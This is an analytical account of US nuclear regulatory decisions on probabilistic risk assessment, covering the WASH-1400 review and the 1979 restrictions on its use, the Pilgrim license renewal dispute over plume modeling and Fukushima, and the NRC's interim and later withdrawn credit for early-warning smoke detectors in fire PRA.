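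The AEC had required a final report and an evaluation of it before the study was applied. The NRC now had both, though the evaluators had not seen the whole report. Use of the study in licensing then grew, according to a December 1978 staff survey that Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the NRC staff, later circulated to the parties in a licensing case. The staff took guidance the Commission had issued in May 1977 as support for this growth.

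### What the review group found

Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the agency appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included Frank von Hippel, a critic of the study, and Herbert Kouts, who had been associated with it.

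Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that event trees and fault trees were a sound method but that WASH-1400 had applied them poorly. They could not tell whether its estimate of core-melt frequency was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds, the range in which the true value should lie, were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

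Operating experience could not confirm the study's estimate. The largest commercial reactors had accumulated about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the usual statistical rule, this record rules out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about one in 100 per reactor-year. That limit is 200 times the study's estimate, so the record was consistent with the estimate and with much higher ones. Von Hippel doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience.

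Data on individual components were also often sparse. Where the team lacked failure records, it relied on simplified models, engineering opinion and, as a last resort, subjective judgment. Lewis and his fellow reviewers did not object to judgment as such. They pointed out that betting odds on horse races match the results closely over time because the people who set them have seen a great many races, but nobody had comparable experience of core melts.

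Another weakness was the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect, disables several components at once. Two pumps that each fail one time in 1,000 will both fail one time in a million if their failures are independent, and one time in 1,000 if whatever stops one always stops the other. WASH-1400's "square root method" took the geometric mean of these two extremes, here about one in 32,000. The calculation uses no evidence of how closely the two pumps' failures are linked, so the answer looks more precise than it is.

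The reviewers harshly criticized the statistics in general. They found that the team had sometimes invented and used wrong methods, and that even correct analyses were often too unclear to follow. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and it kept many of the pessimistic assumptions that regulators habitually make. These choices would raise the risk estimate, but poor treatment of common causes would probably lower it.

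Lewis and colleagues also found that the study team had evaded or failed to acknowledge some cogent criticism. The report was so hard to follow that reviewers could not trace a calculation through it. Some of the NRC staff had become defensive and kept up what the group called a "stubborn defense" of an indefensible calculation about control rods. The critics were partly responsible too. The group complained that in reactor safety a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything", and the serious comments were lost among the rest.

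The AEC staff had pointed out some of these faults in 1974, before publication, when it questioned the treatment of earthquakes and the basis for the uncertainty range. Four years later, the review group was still not convinced that earthquakes contributed negligibly to the risk, and it had the same doubt about fires. Delaying publication would not have helped unless someone had also required the study team to answer the objections.

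The executive summary, the most widely read part, gave too little weight to the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the probabilities. Harold Lewis told the commissioners that it was not a summary of the report. He thought it was meant as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

### Could the numbers still rank accidents?

The review group warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk figures. It was less clear whether the NRC could still use them for ranking, and the commissioners and their staff spent much of a meeting on 14 December 1978 discussing that question. Dell Bunch, who presented the staff's proposed statement, admitted that people seemed to find their own opinions in the group's report.

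Bunch and many of his colleagues favored cautious use of the study. He cited the group's complaint that the NRC had neglected transients (disturbances in normal operation), small leaks of cooling water and human error, all of which WASH-1400 had identified as important contributors to risk. He argued that making this complaint meant giving the study's numbers at least some credence. But one NRC office opposed any use of the study until its main components had been revalidated.

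Harold Lewis had given that office some support at an earlier briefing, where he told the commissioners that he had once trusted the relative probabilities but was moving away from that view. If the error band on one accident sequence was a factor of 100, he did not see how anyone could compare its importance with another's. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself. Kouts was not sure that he agreed, and the other group members at the table did not comment. Hendrie gave more weight to the text that all seven had negotiated than to one member's remarks. Commissioner Peter Bradford thought the others' silence was significant.

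Both sides were partly right, because ranking works only if the two estimates share their errors. If two estimated frequencies may each be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, for unrelated reasons, their ratio may be wrong by a factor of nearly 700, and a ranking based on it is worthless unless the estimates differ enormously. Near the end of the meeting, Hendrie pointed out that uncertainties in the data largely cancel when someone compares two situations using the same method and data. Commissioner John Ahearne, who had pressed the skeptical reading, agreed that such a comparison was much less of a problem.

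The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the safety of nuclear power, wanted the NRC to go much further. Bunch reported that the group considered WASH-1400 discredited. The group argued that the Commission's finding that reactors were safe had rested mainly on the study, so the NRC had to reopen the question through a formal rulemaking. Most of the NRC staff rejected both premises, maintaining that the study had merit and had only supplemented their licensing judgments.

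The survey that accompanied Lewis's letter was the staff's main evidence on the second premise. It found many mentions of WASH-1400 but only two cases in which a specific decision or proposal relied on an absolute risk figure. Harold Denton, the head of reactor regulation, concluded that three matters needed another look. They concerned the proposed Clinch River breeder reactor, accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down, and the reliability of direct-current power supplies.

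The last of these suggests that "supplementary" use could still strongly influence a decision. In July 1977 the staff told the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety that a common failure of both power supplies would lead to core melt with a probability below one in two million. They called this negligible because it was at most 1% of WASH-1400's total of one in 20,000. If the staff's figure had been 100 times too low, this one fault would have equaled the total. The survey nevertheless listed the case among those in which the study had merely supported a staff conclusion. It recommended checking whether the analysis had used the square root method.

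The staff were also judging their own conduct. Denton conceded that most correspondence about the study had not properly described its uncertainties, and that nobody could determine from the record how much the study had influenced the staff's views. D. L. Basdekas, a staff member, argued that reliance on it had contributed to faulty decisions and faulty statements to Congress. The survey is reasonable evidence that few licenses formally depended on WASH-1400, but much weaker evidence about the concerns that staff dismissed because the study made them seem minor.

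### The rules of January 1979

On 18 January 1979 the Commission accepted the review group's findings. In the statement Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, which the staff's December draft had not done, as Ahearne had pointed out. The Commission agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and disowned the overall risk estimate. It also supported wider use of PRA in regulation, so it was objecting to this study's numbers and how people had used them.

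*Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), a memorandum from the NRC's secretary dated the same day, set out the working rules. The first was to send the review group's report and the new statement to everyone who had received WASH-1400, and to include both with any future copies of the study or its summary. At the December meeting, Bradford had read out an office report indicating that the agency had just answered a public request for safety studies with the study's executive summary.

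Four rules then governed the use of the numbers, pending further guidance.

When comparing nuclear power with other risks, the staff had to indicate the wide uncertainty in the study's results and note how hard it is to place high confidence in estimates far below anything experience can confirm. This rule applied to claims like those in the 1975 press release, and the staff could repeat such figures if they added the warning.

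Staff could use PRA techniques to rank accident sequences if the sequences were similar enough that poor data would not invalidate the comparison. To estimate a subsystem's absolute failure probability, they needed adequate data and had to either quantify the uncertainty or show that the analysis was conservative. The similarity condition largely answers Harold Lewis's objection, because sequences built from the same components and data are the most likely to contain the same errors.

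The third and best-known rule is that WASH-1400's estimates of event probabilities "should not be used as the principal basis for any regulatory decision". Staff could still use them to compare alternative designs or requirements if they explicitly considered the review group's criticisms. The word "principal" is the difficulty, because a decision usually has several reasons and the people who make it also say which one was decisive. By the staff's own account, nearly every past use in the survey would have complied.

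The rule for the consequence model was stricter. Staff could not base licensing decisions about individual sites on it until it had been significantly refined and tested for sensitivity to its assumptions. The review group had explained that the part of the model that tracks the spread of radioactive material described reactor sites as a class, so it could be about right on average but badly wrong for a particular valley or coast. Staff could still use the model for relative comparisons if these were not the primary basis for a review. For example, the new rule would have allowed, as supporting evidence, the staff's March 1978 comparison of accident risks at a proposed site called Perryman with those at alternative sites.

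The staff had until 30 June 1979 to write detailed procedures. The NRC now has a formal process for approving PRA methods, but at the time the staff had only these few paragraphs and an internal committee for hard questions.

The remaining instructions required staff to review how far earlier licensing actions, including the Commission's own, had relied on the study. The Commission would then decide whether any of those actions needed changing. Staff also had to examine peer review at the agency, investigate the technical faults, and apply PRA where the review group thought it most useful, such as in setting research and inspection priorities.

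### Three Mile Island and the usual lesson

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the normal water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident combined a transient, a small loss of coolant and human error, the three contributors that the review group had accused the NRC of neglecting.

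Wellock credits WASH-1400 with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident, and writes that its credibility recovered. Lewis and colleagues had drawn attention to those findings six months before the accident, so this credit is not just hindsight. WASH-1400 had also found a check-valve problem that was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. Still, General Electric had reached the same insight without fault trees in the 1960s, when it argued that the AEC's standard accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious.

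The accident supported WASH-1400's ranking but not its absolute estimate. If core melts happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing at least one in the 300 reactor-years that the review group counted was about 1.5%. One event is weak evidence and may have been bad luck, but it suggests that the estimate was too low.

The AEC kept the Reactor Safety Study out of licensing while it was a draft. The reliance that the NRC later had to correct came mostly after publication, when the report was final and had the chairman's praise. Its faults remained, but its draft status was no longer a reason for caution. This chronology does not fit very well with the usual reading of the episode as a warning against relying on a risk analysis before it is ready. Hanauer's question about starting before they knew how also has a reasonable answer, since the attempt produced a usable ranking and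 exposed what the method still lacked.

The NRC erred by repeating an overall risk figure from WASH-1400 that nobody could verify, and by giving too little attention to the study's finding about which accidents mattered most. Nobody can say whether more work on small leaks and operator error would have prevented Three Mile Island. But banning all use of the study until it was sound would have ruled out any of that work that depended on it.

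The AEC had left the most severe accidents, known as Class 9, out of its environmental reviews because it put their probability at about one in 100 million and judged them too improbable to be credible. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC revised that policy in *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, which changed how environmental reviews were to treat severe accidents of very low probability.

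## The Pilgrim license renewal, 2006–2012

Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* had objected that its new method wasn't ready, but the critics in the Pilgrim case wanted a newer method in place of the established one. Pilgrim was a nuclear plant on the coast at Plymouth, Massachusetts. Its owner, Entergy, applied on 25 January 2006 to run it for 20 years beyond June 2012, when its original license would expire. Pilgrim Watch, a local citizens' group, argued without success that Entergy had estimated the harm from a severe accident with too crude a model of the wind. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the state of Massachusetts also tried and failed to get the NRC to hold back the license until the agency had worked out the accident's lessons.

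### Pricing a safety improvement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to take a "hard look" at the environmental effects of a major decision. For a license renewal, the review includes a severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMA) analysis, which lists possible changes to the plant and compares the cost of each with the accident damage it would avert on average. NEPA does not require anyone to make the changes that pass this comparison, and the NRC regards them as additions to its existing safety requirements.

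The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* of 9 February 2012 (CLI-12-01) describes the procedure. The analyst takes the possible accidents and radioactive releases from the plant's PRA and enters them into MACCS2, a computer code that estimates the harm within 50 miles. The code first calculates how the material spreads through the air and settles on the ground. It then estimates radiation doses in the first week, and after that doses and economic losses over up to 30 years, including the cost of relocating people and cleaning up land. In 1979 the NRC had barred the *Reactor Safety Study*'s consequence model from licensing decisions about individual sites, but by 2012 it endorsed guidance that recommended MACCS2 for SAMA analyses.

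Entergy's analysts sorted Pilgrim's possible accidents into 19 categories and simulated each category under 2,336 sets of weather conditions based on a year of hourly records. They averaged the results for each category and multiplied the average by the category's estimated frequency.

A small example shows how the result can depend on the consequence model. All its figures are invented except the uncertainty factor, which the NRC staff used at Pilgrim. Suppose a severe accident happens once in 100,000 years and causes average damage of $5 billion, so the expected damage is $50,000 per year. An extra pump would prevent 40% of that, saving $20,000 per year, or $400,000 over 20 years, ignoring interest. Multiplying by the staff's factor of 1.62 to allow for uncertainty raises the benefit to $648,000, so the pump is not worth buying if it costs $1 million.

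If a better model of the wind raises the average damage by 10%, the pump's benefit becomes about $713,000, which is still less than its cost. If the better model doubles the damage, the benefit is about $1.3 million, which exceeds the cost. The pump breaks even if the damage rises by 54%. A fault in the model therefore matters only if it is large enough to move some rejected change past its break-even point, and a crude model can be good enough if every rejected change is far from its break-even point.

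The factor of 1.62 was the ratio of a pessimistic estimate of the core damage frequency (its 95th percentile) to the mean estimate. It was derived from uncertainty about how often the core melts, not about where the wind carries the release, but it still adds a margin whatever the source of the error. Entergy's analysis identified five changes as potentially worth their cost, and the NRC staff's review raised the number to seven.

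### A plume that cannot turn

MACCS2 contains a "straight-line Gaussian plume model", which divides a release into segments. Each segment keeps moving in the direction the wind was blowing when it was released, even if the wind later changes. As the segment travels, it spreads out around its center line in a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve. In a variable trajectory model, the plume can bend when the wind shifts or when the plume meets hills or coastlines.

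Pilgrim Watch thought the difference was important on a coast, where a sea breeze could blow a plume back onto land after it had drifted out over the water. The group also argued that air over water has little turbulence, so the plume would stay concentrated and create "hot spots" where it came ashore. It claimed that a variable trajectory model with site-specific weather data could raise the estimated cost of an accident by orders of magnitude.

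The first ruling went against the group in 2007. Entergy had rerun its analysis with a wide range of inputs, and two of the three judges on the NRC's licensing board found that this resolved the dispute. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Requesting Additional Briefing)* of June 2009, they accepted that the benefit of a rejected change would have to rise by nearly 100% to alter the result, while correcting all the alleged flaws would alter that benefit by about 2%. They also ruled that objections to the modeling method itself were outside the scope of the case.

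Pilgrim Watch replied that changing the inputs is uninformative if the underlying model is wrong. The logic is sound, because Entergy's runs on the straight-line model included no plumes that turn and so could not measure their effect. Judge Ann Marshall Young, who dissented, thought excluding the Gaussian model left the group's complaint about the weather "meaningless". She accepted that the model might be so pessimistic that the group's evidence did not matter, but said the board could decide this only by weighing the evidence at a hearing.

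On 26 March 2010 the Commission partly reversed the dismissal in an order known as CLI-10-11. Three commissioners took part, according to *Staff Requirements*, the official record of the vote (Vietti-Cook, 2010). They sent the question of the plume model back to the board for a hearing. They upheld the dismissal of the group's complaints about evacuation times and economic costs, and allowed the board to reconsider those complaints only if it first found a serious fault in the plume model.

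### The rule on emerging methods

In CLI-10-11, the Commission also limited what opponents can demand, holding that NEPA does not require an agency to use methods that are still emerging or under development. It relied on *Town of Winthrop v. FAA*, a 2008 case about Boston's airport in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an environmental review by the Federal Aviation Administration. An agency can always gather more data, and at some point it must be free to stop and decide.

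This duty is weaker than the one in the chloroform case, where the drinking water statute required the EPA to use the best available science. NEPA had no such wording, so a reasonable method was enough even if a better one existed. An opponent of a license therefore had to show more than that scientists had adopted newer methods.

But "emerging" is a poor description of variable trajectory models, which were already in official use for other purposes. The NRC's own emergency center used one, called RASCAL, to track releases during an accident. The EPA had a model of changing winds called CALMET, which was part of the plume model that Pilgrim Watch recommended. However, nobody had a version of MACCS2 with such a model built in.

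The rule on emerging methods also did not end the case. The Commission ordered a hearing on whether the known limits of the MACCS2 code could change the result, although it could have simply told Pilgrim Watch that MACCS2 was the accepted code, as the board's majority had more or less done. In a later order that Entergy (2010) quoted in a filing, the Commission explained that a plume model's conclusions would not be wrong merely because it failed to reflect every feature of the weather. Under this approach, an agency may keep an older method without adopting its rival, but it has to consider credible evidence that the older method leads to the wrong decision. That seems a sensible way to divide the burden, provided the opponent can afford to produce the evidence.

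### The comparison of models

More than a year passed before the board ruled, partly because the parties disagreed over what the hearing covered. Mary Lampert, who represented the group without a lawyer, argued in *Pilgrim Watch Motion for Reconsideration of CLI-10-11* (2010) that the Commission had rewritten the group's complaint to exclude cleanup and health costs. The Commission denied the motion. According to Entergy, the group's attempt to disqualify one of the judges then delayed the board by about four months.

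In July 2011 the board rejected the challenge to the plume model. It relied heavily on a 2004 NRC-funded study of whether the straight-line model was adequate for estimating the consequences of severe accidents. The researchers ran MACCS2 and three more advanced models with the same weather and release, then compared average doses at various distances. The results generally agreed within a factor of two. Averaged over rings out to 50 miles, the MACCS2 results were within 10% of those from the most advanced, a three-dimensional model.

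The second figure was the important one. On the 2007 record, the benefit of a rejected change had to nearly double to reverse the rejection. An error of 10% was well short of that, though an error of a factor of two would have been uncomfortably close.

The study's test site was a weakness. The researchers had used relatively flat country in Oklahoma and Kansas, and they warned that the adequacy of MACCS2 might remain unresolved for some special locations. Pilgrim Watch said the coast was one of them. The board found Pilgrim similar enough to the test site in wind and terrain, and it also had evidence from Pilgrim itself. Steven Hanna, an expert for Entergy, had collected records from about 30 weather stations within 50 miles of the plant and used CALMET to trace the paths the wind would take. He and a colleague, Kevin O'Kula, concluded that the straight-line and variable models gave similar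 results for this purpose. O'Kula also compared the traced paths with where people lived and again found no significant effect on the choice of plant changes.

Averaging explains this. A sea breeze may push one hour's plume toward land, and a land breeze may push another hour's plume out to sea. Errors in direction largely cancel if the analyst needs only the average harm over a year of weather and a circle 100 miles across. They would not cancel for an official deciding which town to evacuate tonight, so the NRC used RASCAL in emergencies.

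The NRC and Entergy, which produced the two studies, were both defending the model. But Pilgrim Watch offered no calculation of its own, and its expert, Bruce Egan, did not directly dispute the conclusion for Pilgrim. He suggested only that better modeling might change the result at another site, where a smaller difference would be enough. The judges were unanimous this time. Young, who had dissented in 2007, agreed that no credible error in the plume model could change which measures were worth their cost.

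Pilgrim Watch had a better argument about the order in which the board took the issues. The board asked whether the plume model could change the outcome on its own, with Entergy's economic figures left as they were. But the factors multiply, so a board that examines each one separately can find every error too small to matter and still reach the wrong answer. In the example of the pump, a 30% error in either the plume model or the cleanup costs would not change the result, but the two together raise the benefit by 69%, to about $1.1 million, which is enough for the pump to pass.

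The Commission answered that the group had already failed to support its economic claims with evidence, and that many of those claims had never been part of the case. This was procedurally fair, but it left the combined effect untested. Still, with a plume error of 10%, economic losses would have had to be roughly 80% higher than Entergy assumed to produce the required rise of nearly 100%.

Pilgrim Watch also wanted the analysis to use the 95th percentile of the estimated consequences instead of the mean. The Commission replied that the group had raised this too late, and that the Supreme Court had held that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis. A mean already includes the worst outcomes, weighted by how often they occur, so it is the natural figure to compare with a cost. According to a reply by the NRC staff, the group also made a more basic objection, that multiplying the damage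 by a very small probability shrinks it so far that no change is ever required. Seven changes at Pilgrim did pass the cost comparison, which counts against the claim that the damage shrinks too far, but NEPA did not require Entergy to make even those.

In CLI-12-01 the Commission declined to review the board's ruling. Pilgrim Watch had wanted the NRC to repeat the analysis with a variable trajectory model and compare the results. The Commission replied that this would mean rewriting MACCS2, which went far beyond what NEPA requires, and that nobody had shown a need for it. It also set a strict standard for later cases, under which a dispute about a SAMA analysis merits a hearing only if the alleged fault could credibly make the whole analysis unreasonable. The Commission said, as it had before, that hearings are not "EIS editing sessions" (an EIS is an environmental impact statement).

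The board had in effect asked whether both models led to the same decision, and they did. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to do enough work with the newer method to find out. At Pilgrim, the NRC happened to have paid for a comparison seven years earlier. Without it, the board would have depended much more on the applicant's experts.

### Waiting for the lessons of Fukushima

On 2 May 2011, less than two months after the Fukushima accident, Massachusetts asked the NRC to suspend the Pilgrim renewal while the agency studied what had gone wrong. Pilgrim had the same general type of reactor and containment as the damaged units. The state also asked for a hearing on whether the accident had made the environmental review out of date, and for a waiver from NRC rules. One obstacle was that the NRC had settled the risk from spent fuel pools for all plants together, so a party could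 challenge that finding in a single case only with a waiver.

On 9 September 2011, the Commission ruled on requests to suspend licensing at many plants, including Pilgrim. It concluded that continuing would not endanger the public, obstruct fair decisions or prevent it from applying new rules later. The agency could impose new safety requirements on any operating plant, whether or not its license had been renewed. The Commission also thought it too early to say what the accident meant for environmental reviews. The licensing board then denied the state's requests in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2011) of 28 November, and the Commission rejected the state's appeal the following March.

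The Commission voted on 25 May 2012 to renew the license. The new license, issued four days later, was to run until June 2032. Power Magazine's *NRC Renews Pilgrim Nuclear Plant's Operating License Despite Jaczko Opposition* reported that the outgoing chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had objected, and that the renewal review was the longest up to then.

Massachusetts challenged both the refusal and the renewal in the First Circuit. In its *Mass v NRC Massachusetts Opening Brief*, the state argued that the NRC had committed itself to 20 more years of operation without a hard look at the lessons of Fukushima. The court rejected the challenge in February 2013, finding that the NRC had acted within its discretion and that NEPA did not require it to suspend the renewal. In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, the judges cited *Town of Winthrop* again, this time for the principle that NEPA guarantees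 a process and not a particular outcome.

Both decisions are flawed because an environmental review is supposed to inform the choice to renew, and a safety rule adopted later cannot do that. After renewal, the Backfit Rule generally puts the burden on the agency's staff instead of the company. The timing was also difficult for the state. In 2011 the Commission thought it too soon to judge what the accident meant, but a party that waits for better evidence may find the record closed and face a stricter test for reopening it.

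A suspension would have given the public limited protection, however, because Pilgrim would have kept running under its old license in the meantime. NRC rules let a plant operate until the agency decides on renewal if its owner applies at least five years before the license expires, and Entergy had applied more than six years before. Because the plant could keep running, waiting would also have done Entergy fairly little harm. The main effect would have been to keep the environmental review open and the burden on the company for an unknown period, since the NRC had no fixed date for finishing its work on Fukushima.

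The Commission could have renewed the license on condition that Entergy repeat the SAMA analysis by a set date, using whatever the agency had learned by then. That would have met much of the state's objection without an open-ended delay. Instead the NRC relied on its power to impose the lessons later, an approach that worked poorly at Pilgrim. Entergy decided for commercial reasons to close the plant by June 2019, and asked to postpone compliance with post-Fukushima orders until after the closure. *NRC relaxes Fukushima orders for Pilgrim then asks staff for relaxation "criteria"*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, reports that the NRC staff agreed without the public hearing that the group and Pilgrim Watch had requested. The postponement is defensible under SAMA arithmetic, because new equipment averts much less damage in a plant's last few years than over 20. But the plant closed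 on 31 May 2019 without having to meet those requirements.

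## Fire risk analysis at US reactors and how a new method is approved

At Pilgrim the NRC could keep using an established wind model. It had nothing comparable for fire when it began letting plants justify their fire protection with risk estimates, because researchers were still developing the only detailed method. The NRC and the industry filled the gaps with provisional answers. One gave plants a large credit for installing sensitive smoke detectors, and the NRC withdrew it nearly seven years later.

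### Why plants needed the method early

A fire can disable several safety systems at once if their cables run through the same room. The NRC's older rules address this with fixed requirements, such as fire barriers. In 2001 the National Fire Protection Association, a US standards body, completed NFPA 805, which lets a plant use risk analysis to justify different arrangements. The NRC allowed existing plants to adopt it from July 2004. A plant that did so had to assess the risk of changes to its fire protection, which in practice usually meant building a fire PRA.

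The NRC's research office and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, began work on a fire risk analysis method in 2002 and published it in 2005 as NUREG/CR-6850. According to EPRI and the NRC's 2010 supplement, *Fire Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods Enhancements*, the project had tested the individual parts of the method but never the whole. The first plants to adopt NFPA 805 tested the whole method while preparing their license applications.

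Testing the parts separately can miss a serious overall error because modest errors in several factors multiply, as they did at Pilgrim. Between 2006 and 2009, early users of the method calculated fire risks that the industry thought looked too high, given its record over the previous fifty years.

Saunders and Burns (2014), in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, blame "premature adoption". They write that a few plants were supposed to try the method, and its developers were to revise it before everyone else used it, but this did not fully happen. They recalculated the fire risk at three plants with less pessimistic assumptions. Assuming smaller fires in electrical cabinets, for example, lowered the core damage frequency from fire by 34% to 72%.

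That calculation shows how much the assumption matters, but it does not show that the smaller fires are realistic. Saunders and Burns also worked for ERIN Engineering, a consulting firm that had developed one of the alternative methods they discuss. The 2005 method's assumptions were not always cautious. It halved the probability of certain electrical faults in circuits with a particular type of transformer. Later tests by the NRC and EPRI did not support this reduction, and in June 2013 the NRC stopped plants from using it.

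### Interim answers and an industry panel

In 2006 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed that the NRC answer questions about NFPA 805 as they came up. The NRC agreed and published its answers to these "frequently asked questions" (FAQs) so that every plant could use them. In June 2009 the NRC set a 16-week timetable for the outstanding questions about the fire PRA method. Its staff would draft a position, take comments from EPRI and then from the industry and the public, and issue a final version. By April 2010 the NRC had completed 15 answers on fire PRA, all of them interim, pending further research or formal endorsement.

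The answer on oil fires at main feedwater pumps illustrates how little data the staff sometimes had. These pumps hold several hundred gallons of oil. The 2005 method assumed that at least 10% of the oil burned in every such fire, which is a severe fire. The industry's database contained 15 oil fires at these pumps, and none was known to have been that large. The staff counted 12 of them fully and three doubtful ones as half each, for a total of 13.5. They then used a standard statistical formula that adds half an event to the number of large fires and one to the total, so that the estimate is never zero:

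0.5 / 14.5 = 3.4%.

The share of fires that burned at least 10% of the oil thus fell from 100% to 3.4%. For five of the 15 fires, the records did not show how much oil had burned. The staff plausibly reasoned that someone would have described a large fire in more detail. But if one fire that the staff had counted fully was large, the estimate would be about 10% (1.5 / 14.5).

The answer on how often fires start had a better safeguard. EPRI had reanalyzed fires up to the year 2000 and concluded that most kinds had become rarer since about 1990. The NRC wanted to check this against later fires, but that analysis was not ready. In the meantime, the agency let plants use EPRI's lower frequencies on condition that they repeated the calculation with the old ones wherever the data were sparse. If the old frequencies led to a different decision, the plant had to address the difference. At the three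 plants that Saunders and Burns examined, the new frequencies lowered the estimated core damage frequency from fire by 21% to 25%, so many decisions would probably have been the same with the old ones.

The industry also set up a panel, led by EPRI, to review new fire methods. The panel accepted ERIN's method for electrical cabinets for certain uses, with one dissent. This method used separate data for different types of cabinet instead of treating them as one group. The NRC then told NEI that it did not endorse the method for regulatory decisions, and asked applicants for results calculated without it.

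This was a reasonable way to treat a method that the NRC had not accepted. Applicants could still submit it, but the staff could see how much the results depended on it. ERIN's method cut the core damage frequency from fire by 65% at one of the three plants, compared with 8% and 12% at the others. The dissenting panel member had argued that detailed modeling of each fire would give similar results without the new method. Saunders and Burns reply that detailed modeling did not do so for some plant layouts, and that companies spent heavily on trying to replace the method. Those companies had relied on the approval of a panel whose decisions did not bind the NRC.

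### The credit for early-warning smoke detectors

Some smoke detectors draw air out of an electrical cabinet through tubes and react to traces of smoke from overheating parts, ideally long before anything ignites. Telephone companies had used them extensively. The operator of the Harris plant in North Carolina, one of the first plants to adopt NFPA 805, wanted to install them in a location that contributed heavily to the plant's fire risk. In March 2008, the industry filed FAQ 08-0046 on how much credit a PRA should give these detectors.

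The 2005 method allowed five extra minutes to put out a fire in a cabinet with a detector inside, a figure that apparently came from a single laboratory test. Under the NRC's 2014 figures for electrical fires, the probability that such a fire is still burning after t minutes is exp(−0.0975t), so five more minutes reduce the probability of failing to put it out in time by a factor of exp(0.0975 × 5), or about 1.6.

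Harris wanted a factor of 100. EPRI had estimated up to 167 in a 2008 report. The NRC's interim position of November 2009 used an event tree with these failure probabilities:

- The detector fails to give an alert: 0.01.
- Plant staff fail to respond and find the cabinet in time: 0.01, or 0.005 if the detector identifies the individual cabinet.
- A trained person waiting at the cabinet fails to control the fire before it damages anything outside: 0.001.

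Suppose that without the new detector a cabinet fire would cause such damage 41% of the time. If the detector covers several cabinets, the probability of damage becomes

(0.99 × 0.99 × 0.001) + (0.0199 × 0.41) = 0.0091,

where 0.0199 is the probability that either the detector or the response to it fails. The detector has reduced the chance of damage by a factor of 45.

The calculation assumes that every fire in the cabinet begins with slow overheating and that staff get at least an hour's warning. A plant could assume this for low-voltage cabinets if an inspection found no parts that fail quickly, such as cooling fans. Otherwise it had to adjust the figure. In an example from the EPRI and NRC supplement, two of a cabinet's 27 components fail quickly. If that means 2/27 of the fires start without warning, the reduction in the example above falls from 45 to about 11.

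The NRC staff acknowledged that the available tests measured the detectors' sensitivity but not how often, or for how long, equipment overheats slowly before it burns. The credit therefore depended most on an untested assumption. In other respects the staff were cautious. They gave no credit for the chance that technicians would cut the power and prevent the fire, and they limited the position to low-voltage cabinets, although EPRI had wanted to include other equipment.

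Raymond Gallucci, an NRC fire risk analyst, gave a less flattering account in a dissent that the NRC has published. He had been on the team that first worked on the question, and he wrote that it had a manufacturer's test results pointing to at most a tenfold reduction. Managers then gave the work to a different group, which relied heavily on EPRI's report and arrived at a maximum of 50-fold. In his view, this suited both Harris, which avoided other modifications, and the NRC office that wanted the first plants to finish quickly. Gallucci was a party to the dispute, but he and his colleagues published their lower estimate at a conference in 2011, long before the NRC withdrew the credit.

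| Basis for the credit | Reduction in the chance of fire damage |
|---|---|
| 2005 method, five extra minutes | About 1.6, by the 2014 figures |
| EPRI report, 2008 | Up to 167 |
| NRC interim position, 2009 | Up to about 50 |
| Gallucci and colleagues' conference paper, 2011 | 3 to 10 |
| Gallucci's dissent, using the later research | 5.9 for low-voltage cabinets, 3.4 for others |

### How the NRC withdrew it

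The NRC had commissioned research to check the interim position. It published a draft for comment in July 2015 and the final report in December 2016. *Determining the Effectiveness, Limitations, and Operator Response* (usually known as NUREG-2180) combined detector tests with a review of operating experience and an analysis of how plant staff respond to an alert.

Gallucci used results from this research to re-estimate the credit. He took 72% as the share of fires in low-voltage cabinets that a detector could catch before flames appeared, and 50% for other cabinets. The 72% figure accounts for most of the change. If 28% of fires give no early warning and the rest of the interim calculation stays the same, the reduction factor falls from 45 to 3.4. Better detectors or faster staff would raise it little, because most of the remaining damage comes from fires that start without warning.

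On 1 July 2016 the NRC announced that it would retire the interim position on 29 July, when NUREG-2180 was still a draft. The day before the retirement took effect, Victoria Anderson of NEI objected in *Industry Response to the July 1, 2016 Letter* (Anderson, 2016). She argued that a trial of the draft method had revealed gaps and produced results that did not match operating experience. She wanted the NRC to keep the interim position until it had a realistic replacement. She also warned that plants would have less reason to install and maintain the detectors if their risk analyses showed little benefit from them.

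The NRC answered the industry's criticisms that October in its *Response to Letter Regarding Industry Tabletop Pilot Exercise of Draft NUREG-2180*. It explained that the interim position was based on the staff's understanding of the detectors and of how equipment fails, while the new report was the most complete evaluation so far. The NRC declined NEI's suggestion to ask a panel of experts how long equipment overheats before it burns, saying that data are preferable to judgment and that the timing had little effect on the results.

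Gallucci, by contrast, thought the replacement still gave too much credit. It assumed that someone would wait at the cabinet for as long as necessary. It also borrowed data from the main control room, where staff are always present and put out a fire in 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 10.2 minutes for electrical fires elsewhere. In one of the report's examples, using the electrical-fire data instead raises the probability of failing to put out the fire from 0.11 to 0.31. After retiring, he returned to the subject in *Risk-Reduction Credit for Very Early Warning Fire Detection at Nuclear Power Plants* (Gallucci, 2019).

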